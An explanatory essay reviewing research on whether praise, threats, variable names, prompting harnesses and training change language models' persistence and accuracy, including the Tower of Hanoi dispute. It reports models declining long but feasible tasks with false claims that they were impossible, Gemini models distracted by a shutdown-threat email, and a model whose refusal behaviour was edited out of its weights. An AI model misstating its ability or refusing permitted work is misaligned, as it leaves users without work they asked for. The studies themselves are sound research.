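The Nikodym problem concerns a plane with only q² points, where q is the square of a prime number. A Nikodym set is a collection of these points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then reran the search and told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually sets that left out about the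 full number. For q = 10,201 (101²), q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000.

Like "You can do this", this hint mainly conveys that success is possible. But it is also a mathematical fact that sets a precise target, and the exponent 3/2 may be a clue to structures that exist only when q is a square. Telling GPT-5 Pro that the black hole equation had symmetries would have been a similar hint. The AlphaEvolve result suggests that such a hint can help a great deal, although the team describes only one search with the hint and one without.

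### Career pleas and a captain's log

In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds an emotional appeal such as "This is critical for my career" to the question. According to Udandarao's *Let My Crush See Me*, EmotionPrompt improved performance on a range of benchmarks.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested "positive thinking" on three open-weight models. They combined five openings, three task descriptions and four closings into 60 system messages (standing instructions placed before the question). The openings included "You are highly intelligent", the closings included "This will be fun!", and each part could also be blank. They tested every message on up to 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

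| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | No system message | Average of the 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No | 9% | 10.5% | 8–11% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 35% | 40.3% | 35–44% |
| Llama2-13B | No | 7% | 7.1% | 7–8% |
| Llama2-13B | Yes | 47% | 45.4% | 41–49% |
| Llama2-70B | No | 18% | 16.3% | 16–18% |
| Llama2-70B | Yes | 63% | 66.2% | 62–70% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's score from 18% to 63%, while the system messages changed it by only two or three points on average, lowering it in one case and raising it in the other. The messages most clearly helped Mistral-7B when it reasoned step by step, where it scored at least as high with every message as with a blank one. Even that benefit may have little to do with positive thinking, because some of the messages contained only the instruction "Solve the following math question".

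Battle and Gollapudi also had each model write its own system messages, while software kept the ones that scored best. One message for Llama2-70B asked it to "plot a course through this turbulence" and supplied "Captain's Log" as the start of its answer. They joke that an affinity for Star Trek improves the model's mathematics. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to choose it. On 50 others it scored 52%, while the model scored 60% with no system message. The difference between 52% and 60% is four questions, so the prompt may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. A search through many prompts will usually find one that happens to suit the questions used in the search.

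### Threats and tips

In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger test from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They gave five models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions, with ten options each, from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, the only reasoning model. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

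One prompt was plain. Others offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. Another, based on EmotionPrompt, said the question was very important to the user's career. The two longest prompts told stories. In one, an email warned that the model would be shut down unless it got every trial right. In the other, the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn $1 billion for a good job.

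Most of these prompts made no clear difference. Of 80 comparisons with the plain prompt (eight prompts, five models and two sets of questions), 15 were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four. Fourteen of the 15 involved the two Gemini models and the other involved o4-mini, while neither version of GPT-4o showed a significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small. On the science questions, for example, the career plea changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by about four points.

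The two story prompts had the largest effects. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions, but this reflects fewer serious attempts rather than less skill, because the models often discussed the email instead of answering. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same questions by nearly ten points, which is too much to attribute to chance. But the story also called the model an expert and said that its predecessor had been killed for not validating its work. This may have led the model to check its answers more carefully, and the money may have been irrelevant.

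Prompts changed accuracy on individual questions much more than they changed the average. Accuracy on one question could rise by as much as 36 points or fall by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that prompts can matter a lot for a particular question, but that nobody can predict which prompt will help with which question.

Chance may explain many of these swings. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time under any prompt. The difference between two sets of 25 answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and a rise of 36 points or more will occur in about one comparison in 120. The study made thousands of such comparisons. Some of the swings may still be real, and rerunning the questions whose scores changed most would help show which. If the prompts caused the changes, those scores would move in the same direction again.

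### A crush who is watching

Udandarao's own experiment, which he presented at a 2026 workshop, produced some of the largest gains. He told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Your crush is secretly watching how you answer", and asked for its "best possible effort". A longer version added that the model was exceptionally capable and that only its highest effort and precision would impress the crush.

| Test | Plain prompt | Crush and best effort | Elaborate version |
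|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K, 50 questions) | 54.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge, 20 questions) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| True-or-false logic | 87.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Judging causes | 74.3% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| Working out dates | 84.8% | 87.6% | 71.2% |

The 14-point gain on word problems is seven questions out of 50, from a single run. The science gain is one question out of 20. A score of 5% is far below what random guessing would give on a multiple-choice test, so the software that read the answers probably missed most of the correct ones. If it also missed correct answers on other tests, a prompt could have raised the score just by making the model write its answer in a form the software recognised.

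The logic gain is large and comes from a full test set, so it is probably real. But a plain instruction to think step by step also scored 100% there. In a word problem that Udandarao gives as an example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The model worked out both amounts with the plain prompt but gave a total of two, whereas with the crush prompt it wrote out 2 + 1 = 3. The crush prompt may thus have worked by getting the model to write down more of its calculation, and its request for best effort could have done that without the mention of a crush.

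The elaborate version, which contains the most praise, did no better than the plain prompt on word problems and worse on questions about causes and dates. Even the simple version lowered the score on causes by about 14 points, measured on a full test set. These results don't support a general rule that models do better when someone flatters or watches them.

### Tests from 2026

Two papers from April 2026 also found modest effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested first-person emotional sentences placed before the question. Using the same fixed sentence for every question usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and the direction depended on the task, the model and the emotion. Choosing a suitable emotion for each question gave more reliable gains over both no emotion and the average fixed sentence. That suggests some of the variation between questions is predictable,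 which Meincke and colleagues doubted.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) compared the effects of encouragement, joy, anger and insecurity on factual questions, using sentences written by people and by a language model. Encouragement written by people had the largest effect, but it changed accuracy by only 2.2%, compared with 0.6% for encouragement written by a language model. Angry sentences written by people lowered accuracy by about 0.1%. The paper suggests this may reflect models giving up accuracy to please a frustrated user, though a change that small hardly needs an explanation. The paper calls the value of emotional prompts for factual accuracy uncertain.

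Both papers predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models still respond to tone. The Wharton results are slight evidence that the newer models respond less, since only one of 16 comparisons showed an effect on o4-mini, but o4-mini is just one small reasoning model from 2025.

### Changing the names of the variables

Models can be sensitive to wording in a different way. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. The mathematics stayed the same. The table shows what V became in a problem about a buoy of volume V, along with the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the whole set.

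| Kind of name | What V became | o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | V | 51.5% |
| Helpful | volume | 52.8% |
| Unrelated word | calendar | 47.6% |
| Misleading term | surfacearea | 49.5% |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza | 46.8% |

Helpful variable names made no clear difference, but random letters lowered o3's score by nearly five points. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worse with random variable names, falling from 58.8% to 47.1% on a sample of 85 problems.

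Hao and colleagues then added a short instruction to 100 of the problems with random names, telling o3 to rename the variables back into clear, standard symbols. The model's accuracy rose from 48% to 58%. The p-value was 0.077, so a difference at least this large would turn up in about 8% of such tests if the instruction had no effect. With a longer instruction, which also told the model to write a summary of the new names, accuracy rose only to 53%.

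The instruction probably helps, but by less than ten points. Random names lowered o3's score by only 4.7 points on the full set, so an instruction that just reversed that drop should recover about that much. The rest of the gain could be luck, or the instruction could make the model read the problem more carefully in general. Giving o3 the same instruction with the original names would distinguish these explanations, because there would be no drop to reverse.

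This kind of sensitivity has a different cause from sensitivity to praise. The names are part of the problem, and the model uses them to work out what each quantity means. If a volume is named "surfacearea", formulas for area are more likely to appear in the answer. The renaming instruction gives the model a specific step that removes this obstacle. "You can do this" leaves the problem unchanged and gives no information about how to solve it. In the formula from the beginning, clear names should raise the success rate of serious attempts, whereas praise should mainly make serious attempts more common.

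Another experiment in the same paper supports this distinction. Hao and colleagues took problems that four models had solved with the original names but failed after the renaming, and asked again in three ways:

| Added to the renamed problem | Share then solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23–27% |
| The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the new names | 23–31% |
| The opening of an expert's solution | 35–44% |

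The ranges cover the four kinds of names. The expert's opening was slightly shorter on average than the model's own, so the gain came from its content rather than from extra text. It often specified a method or a form for the answer that the model had not yet chosen.

The first row also gives a baseline for judging the effect of encouragement. When the researchers simply asked again, the models solved about a quarter of the problems they had just failed.

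### Why short questions may miss the effect

These tests are good evidence that praise and threats do little for a model that is already answering the question. They are weaker evidence about research tasks that last for days, because a model can give up on a research task but almost always answers a multiple-choice question. A model that makes no serious attempt can also guess, so the formula for a multiple-choice test needs an extra term:

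P(correct) = a × s + (1 − a) × g.

Here a is the chance of a serious attempt, s is the success rate of serious attempts and g is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a model makes a serious attempt at 98% of questions, gets 60% of those right and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.25, or 59.3%. Encouragement that made every attempt serious would raise this to 60%. Even the Wharton study would probably not detect a gain of 0.7 points, because its margin of error for the career plea was about 2.5 points either way. The same encouragement could matter far more on a famous open problem that a model seldom attempts seriously.

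Long tasks also give a model many chances to stop. Suppose a project has 50 points at which the model could declare the job finished or impossible, and it continues 98% of the time at each one. It will reach the end in 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰). If encouragement raised the chance of continuing to 99.5%, it would reach the end in 78% of runs. A change of 1.5 percentage points in a single decision would be hard to see in a benchmark of short questions, but here it more than doubles the number of completed runs. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that agents are more open to emotional influence than single answers because the software calls the model many times.

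The same arithmetic applies to harmful effects. A prompt that made a model slightly more likely to stray from the task at each step, as the Gemini models did with the shutdown email, could cause a long run to fail. A model that stays on task to the end will still fail if it lacks the mathematics to solve the problem.

AlphaEvolve differs from both kinds of task. At each step the language model is asked to write another program, so it can rarely give up. The system may call the model thousands of times and builds on the best results, so rare successes matter more than the average. Suppose one proposal in 5,000 beats the record. A search with 5,000 proposals then has a 63% chance of success. If praise raised the rate to two in 5,000, the chance would be 86%, although the average quality of the proposals would hardly change. Praise might do this by making the proposals bolder or more varied,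 which could explain Gómez-Serrano's impression. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker language model sometimes improved a search, and they think the added variety may be why. But nobody has shown that praise makes the proposals more varied.

The renamed Putnam problems offer an easy way to test whether encouragement keeps models from giving up. When Claude Opus 4 solved a problem with its original names but failed it with misleading ones, 63% of the failed answers were either very short or less than a quarter as long as the original solution. Hao and colleagues interpret this as the model giving up. The figure was 5% for o3 and zero for GPT-4o. If encouragement makes serious attempts more common, it should reduce the number of very short answers from Claude Opus 4 and have almost no effect on GPT-4o. If it helped both models equally, it would have to work in some other way.

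## Could not or would not: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it had about eight disks. Critics replied that the models could solve the puzzle but wouldn't write out so many moves. The puzzle is a good test case for this dispute because its method is simple and software can check every move.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the smaller ones on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

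T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The shortest solution takes 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

### The collapse at about eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others, which involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and restacking blocks. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program replayed each list of moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

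Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Its accuracy fell sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of the 1,023 required. The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. "The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

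*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in *Communications of the ACM*, sided with Apple but conceded that many people also fail at eight disks. It replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, so human failure doesn't excuse a machine that fails at the same task.

### Moves the models declined to write

Some of the models' own answers suggest that they weren't trying. Goedecke quotes DeepSeek-R1 on the ten-disk puzzle: "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It was possible, because 1,023 moves at about ten tokens each take about 10,000 tokens, or 16% of the budget. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, quotes another model that stopped "to avoid making this too long". A replicator quoted in *give me a reason ing model* found that above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the algorithm and then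 wrote out its answer without working through individual moves. That would explain why the reasoning became shorter.

Apple's researchers analysed only answers in the requested format, so they probably left out outright refusals. But a list of moves that broke off early could still have counted as a failure.

Output limits explain less of the models' failure. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token budget has room for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). The first version of Apple's paper included larger puzzles, which no model could have completed, and the revised version drops them. But the models failed at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen originally assumed that a model rewrites the entire list after every move, which would use up the budget at seven disks and so explain this failure too. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers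 pointed out that models don't do this.

The critics were right about the river crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In the larger versions, Apple used a boat that holds three people, which can't get six or more pairs across. The models scored zero on these impossible versions. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, but note that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

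Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) gave a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for up to three pairs, so at least part of the earlier failure was specific to the models Apple tested. It also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back repeatedly, finishing in 197 crossings without anyone leaving their own agent. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

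Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student letting software do the integrals in a maths exam. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows only that the models knew the method, but that helps to explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference.

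Apple's researchers answered that objection by repeating the test on the less familiar checkers puzzle, and again supplying the algorithm didn't help. But this algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so following it by hand requires a long search. That made it much less helpful than the method for the Tower of Hanoi.

### Small errors over many moves

A model that tries its best can still fail, because one slip ruins the whole answer. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves:

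| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate from one move in 1,000 to one in 10,000 turns a likely failure at ten disks into a likely success, even if the model's understanding and willingness stay the same.

A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, though. If a model solves five disks 95% of the time, the formula predicts it will solve eight disks 66% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18% of the time. Something must get worse as the puzzle grows, and that could be the model's accuracy or its effort.

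Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that it is accuracy. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first part of a ten-disk solution, and varied how many moves they requested. They shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised answer, and supplied a simple rule for which disk to move next. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists. Their explanation is that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant earlier tokens, and that these small errors build up together until one of them changes a token. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of writing c moves correctly is

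1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. If this gives 95% for the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, it gives only 4% for the 255 moves of the eight-disk one. Accumulating errors can therefore produce a sudden collapse in a model that never gives up.

One of Apple's findings is harder to explain this way. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, because the two largest disks stay still until the other 10 have moved. So Claude failed at moves it could get right in a smaller puzzle. The two extra disks may have made the position harder to track, but Claude may also have worked less carefully because the task looked too long. Apple could have tested this by asking for only the first 100 moves of each puzzle.

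Shojaee and colleagues also turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the collapse came at eight disks instead of nine. They take this as evidence that the length of the list isn't the problem. But the most likely token can also be wrong, and without randomness the model tends to make the same mistake every time.

A single transcript can contain both errors and early stopping. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that got the first 22 moves of the seven-disk puzzle right and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63 of 127, which would have been the right number of moves for six disks.

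Goedecke removed the reluctance from a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, using software that edits a model's weights to stop it refusing requests. The edited model attempted the eight-disk puzzle but failed about halfway through. This was an informal trial on a small model, but it shows that a model can be both reluctant to attempt a problem and unable to solve it, and that removing the reluctance may only reveal the inability.

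Goedecke calls reluctance the main problem behind Apple's results, which is plausible for ten disks or more, where DeepSeek-R1's output described the task as impossible. At eight disks, errors probably mattered more than reluctance. The list of moves was short, and Apple's models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50, well before length should have mattered.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

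If models fail because the full list of moves looks too long, asking for it in pieces should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a fixed number of moves, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next batch. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with problems starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but kept looping without making progress.

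This is good evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show that the model couldn't follow the method, because the researchers reused Apple's prompts, which don't supply the method by default. A model given only a half-finished position has to work out the plan again each time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, supplied the method and got a very different result. Their harness used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle with no mistakes. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The harness repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because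 these were more often wrong.

If the model gets a move right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model that answers once per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Repeating each move until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The calculation assumes that repeated answers fail independently, which was nearly but not entirely true, as one move took 18 rounds of voting.

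The harness tracked the position, corrected slips and never required a long list of moves, so it removed the opportunity to give up as well as most of the errors. Its success therefore can't show whether giving up or making errors had stopped earlier models, but it does show that a weak model can carry out every step of a very long solution when other software organises the work.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, come closer to separating the two. They gave the models the solution method and compared three ways of running them. In the first, the model had to write the whole solution at once. In the second, it could stop at any point, and the harness then restarted it from the position it had reached. In the third, each call asked for only one move. If a model fails only because it avoids long answers, restarts should fix the problem, because it can stop without failing. But one move per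 call generally worked better, which suggests that models also made errors in the moves between restarts. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the harder puzzles, where it did better with restarts.

Voting can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move in puzzles of up to 12 disks, so the right answer could win a vote. On the checkers puzzle, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one checker from a long row of identical ones. Adding votes on those moves only made the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé changed the harness so that when answers disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead and the software combined predictions from neighbouring positions. o4-mini then solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs.

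Prompts can also reduce errors. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that each digit was labelled with its place. Flash then outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. Unlike "keep going", this instruction told the model how to avoid a particular kind of error.

### What stronger models changed

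Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested long mechanical work without any planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then a sequence of words, and asked for the sum of the numbers. Each step requires looking up a number and adding it. The team searched for the longest sequence that each model could finish in one answer with at least 80% accuracy:

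| Model | Steps | Accuracy per step implied by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 did 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The improvement came from a stronger model that reasons before answering. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete more than six steps.

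Models without long reasoning also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers inserted wrong sums into the conversation, accuracy on later steps fell, even in larger models. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem. Seeing earlier mistakes can't explain a model's first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, which is enough to fail the puzzle, but it helps explain why the model doesn't recover in transcripts like Qwen3-4B's.

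If GPT-5 were as accurate on Hanoi moves as on these sums, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because additions can be done in any order while each Hanoi move depends on the last. GPT-5's result on the sums is also evidence of willingness, since it must have done a long, dull calculation without giving up.

Newer models have also improved at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly created planning tasks and checked the answers with software. Without encouragement or a special harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program.

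### Whether newer models still decline

Goedecke predicted in July 2025 that models would stop refusing long manual tasks by the end of that year. In 2026, he judged that this had mostly happened and that models now reliably do such tasks when asked, including one of his own tests, counting to 100 in English and French. This is one user's experience, and counting to 100 is far shorter than a ten-disk solution. But together with GPT-5's long sums, it suggests that most of the reluctance to do ordinary mechanical work has gone. It is weaker evidence about open research problems, on which Claude Mythos Preview still gave up in 2026.

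Newer models often avoid manual work by writing a program. Goedecke found it hard to persuade GPT-5.6 Sol to do a task by hand. A correct list of moves produced by a program does not show that the model would have written the moves itself, or that it could have done so without mistakes. Using a program is not a sign of weakness either. O'Reilly's *hanoi turned upside down* describes a Qwen model that answered with a program, and argues that a sensible person faced with 32,767 moves would do the same.

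A refusal can also be correct. The 15-disk puzzle needs about 328,000 tokens, more than any of the models Apple tested could write in one answer. A model is therefore right to say it can't list all those moves, though it would be wrong to say this about ten disks. Goedecke points out that an observer often can't tell whether a model misjudges its ability or has some idea of its output limit. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies this kind of behaviour, using Tower of Hanoi prompts to look for signs of what it calls "context anxiety" in long conversations.

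Eight disks would make a better test of a 2026 model than 15, because the full solution takes 2,550 tokens, well within any modern limit. Researchers could turn off code tools, ask for every move and run the prompt 50 times, counting refusals, unfinished lists and illegal moves separately. They could then repeat the test with a sentence added to the prompt that gives the length of the answer and the number of tokens available. If refusals became rarer, the model had probably misjudged its limit. If they continued, the cause would more likely be a habit of avoiding manual work. The illegal moves in the completed lists would show how much of the original failure was a real lack of accuracy.

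## Training models to give up or to persist

Encouragement in a prompt lasts for one conversation, but training changes a model's weights, so any tendency it creates to give up or persist carries over to every conversation. In recent experiments, researchers have made models give up more readily, and have also greatly raised models' mathematics scores, using changes that taught the models little or no new mathematics.

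### Learning to give up from everyday events

The "incapable" models that so often chose "I don't know" were also more likely to give up on hard problems. Wu and colleagues started with 173 everyday situations and questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote short first-person replies as someone who believed they were incapable, capable, worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable, with about 343 replies for each belief. At most 1.2% of the replies contained a word that named the belief, and only three of the situations concerned knowledge or exams.

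The researchers trained ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran all the behavioural tests on three of the smaller models and four of the tests on another, Qwen3.5-9B. To measure giving up, they showed a model a hard problem and compared the probabilities it assigned to prewritten replies that either gave up or kept trying. The table shows the difference between each negative belief and its positive counterpart, across five sets of trained copies of the three fully tested models.

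| Measure | Incapable vs capable | Worthless vs worthy | Unlovable vs lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up on hard problems (points) | +9.4 to +20.9 | +10.2 to +14.4 | −1.6 to +10.7 |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer is wrong (points) | +9.2 to +13.9 | +1.9 to +12.5 | +0.1 to +9.8 |
| Stated confidence (scale of 1 to 9) | −0.7 to −2.3 | −1.4 to −2.5 | −0.9 to −1.4 |

Training can make a model more likely to give up on mathematics even when the training texts are about late buses. Teaching a model to sound worthless had about the same effect as teaching it that it is incapable, so a model that gives up on a famous problem may have learned to be negative in general rather than to rate its own mathematics poorly.

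Prompts had the same effect without training. Stating the belief in one sentence of the prompt produced a gap in giving up of 21 to 34 points between "incapable" and "capable" in four models, compared with 10 to 21 points when the same models were trained. Across four kinds of behaviour and four models, prompts reproduced 14 of the 16 effects of training.

The models only chose between replies and didn't have to solve the problems, so the study doesn't show that more persistent models solve more of them. The effect on scores could be small. If a model solves 5% of the hard problems it seriously attempts, giving up 15 percentage points more often lowers its score by only 0.75 percentage points (0.15 × 0.05). The study also compares two trained versions with each other, so the "capable" one may be no more persistent than the original model.

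### Pushing a model in one direction

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that can be added to these activations to change the model's behaviour without new instructions. Wu and colleagues calculated such vectors from the changes that training had made and added them to untrained models. In the best settings, this shifted the models' answers to a questionnaire about the six beliefs by 30–60% as much as training had.

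Researchers can also train a steering vector directly. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes the behaviour behind its correct answers more likely. The paper compares training all of the model's weights with training only one steering vector per layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B means changing about 131,000 numbers instead of eight billion.

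| Test | Model | Before training | Full training | Steering vectors | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
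| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

The steering vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from full training in every case, and in one case they outperformed full training. A steering vector is the same for every problem and token, so it has little room to store problem-solving methods. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies skills the model already has.

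That conclusion assumes, as they acknowledge, that a steering vector can't create new skills. Some of the gain also has little to do with reasoning. Training rewarded only correct answers written inside a box, so a score of 1% on school word problems probably means the model rarely used the box. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more convincing, because that model scored 66% before the experiment.

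Part of the gain can come from a single word. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained one vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This gave more than half the gain of full training, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

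### "Okay" and "Chicken"

The effect of opening words can be even larger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. They wrote the first two tokens of each answer and let the model continue. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy rose from 42% to 78% when its answers began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". A version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting answers with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

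The researchers found these openings without looking at the correct answers. They collected 20 openings that each model was already likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

Reinforcement learning seems to teach the models to use these openings themselves. It raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B, and of "Alright," from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, each model's predictions from the same text were mostly similar before and after training. When the original Olmo-3-7B continued from an opening written by the trained version, it was about as accurate as the trained version.

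"Okay" contains neither mathematics nor encouragement. It works because of the text that followed it in training. Late in its training, Olmo-3-7B had read many long solutions written by other models, and 83% of these began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part of the training text and trained the model again from an earlier point. Without the edit, a model whose answer began with "Chicken" scored 2.4%, and on one problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. With the edit, it scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". (Both scores are well below 78% because these models trained on a tenth as much text at this stage.)

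The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then produced 17% accuracy, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". So an instruction can work because of the text that usually followed it in training, even if its words make no sense. The same may be true of "You can do this", which would help explain why praise affected models so differently.

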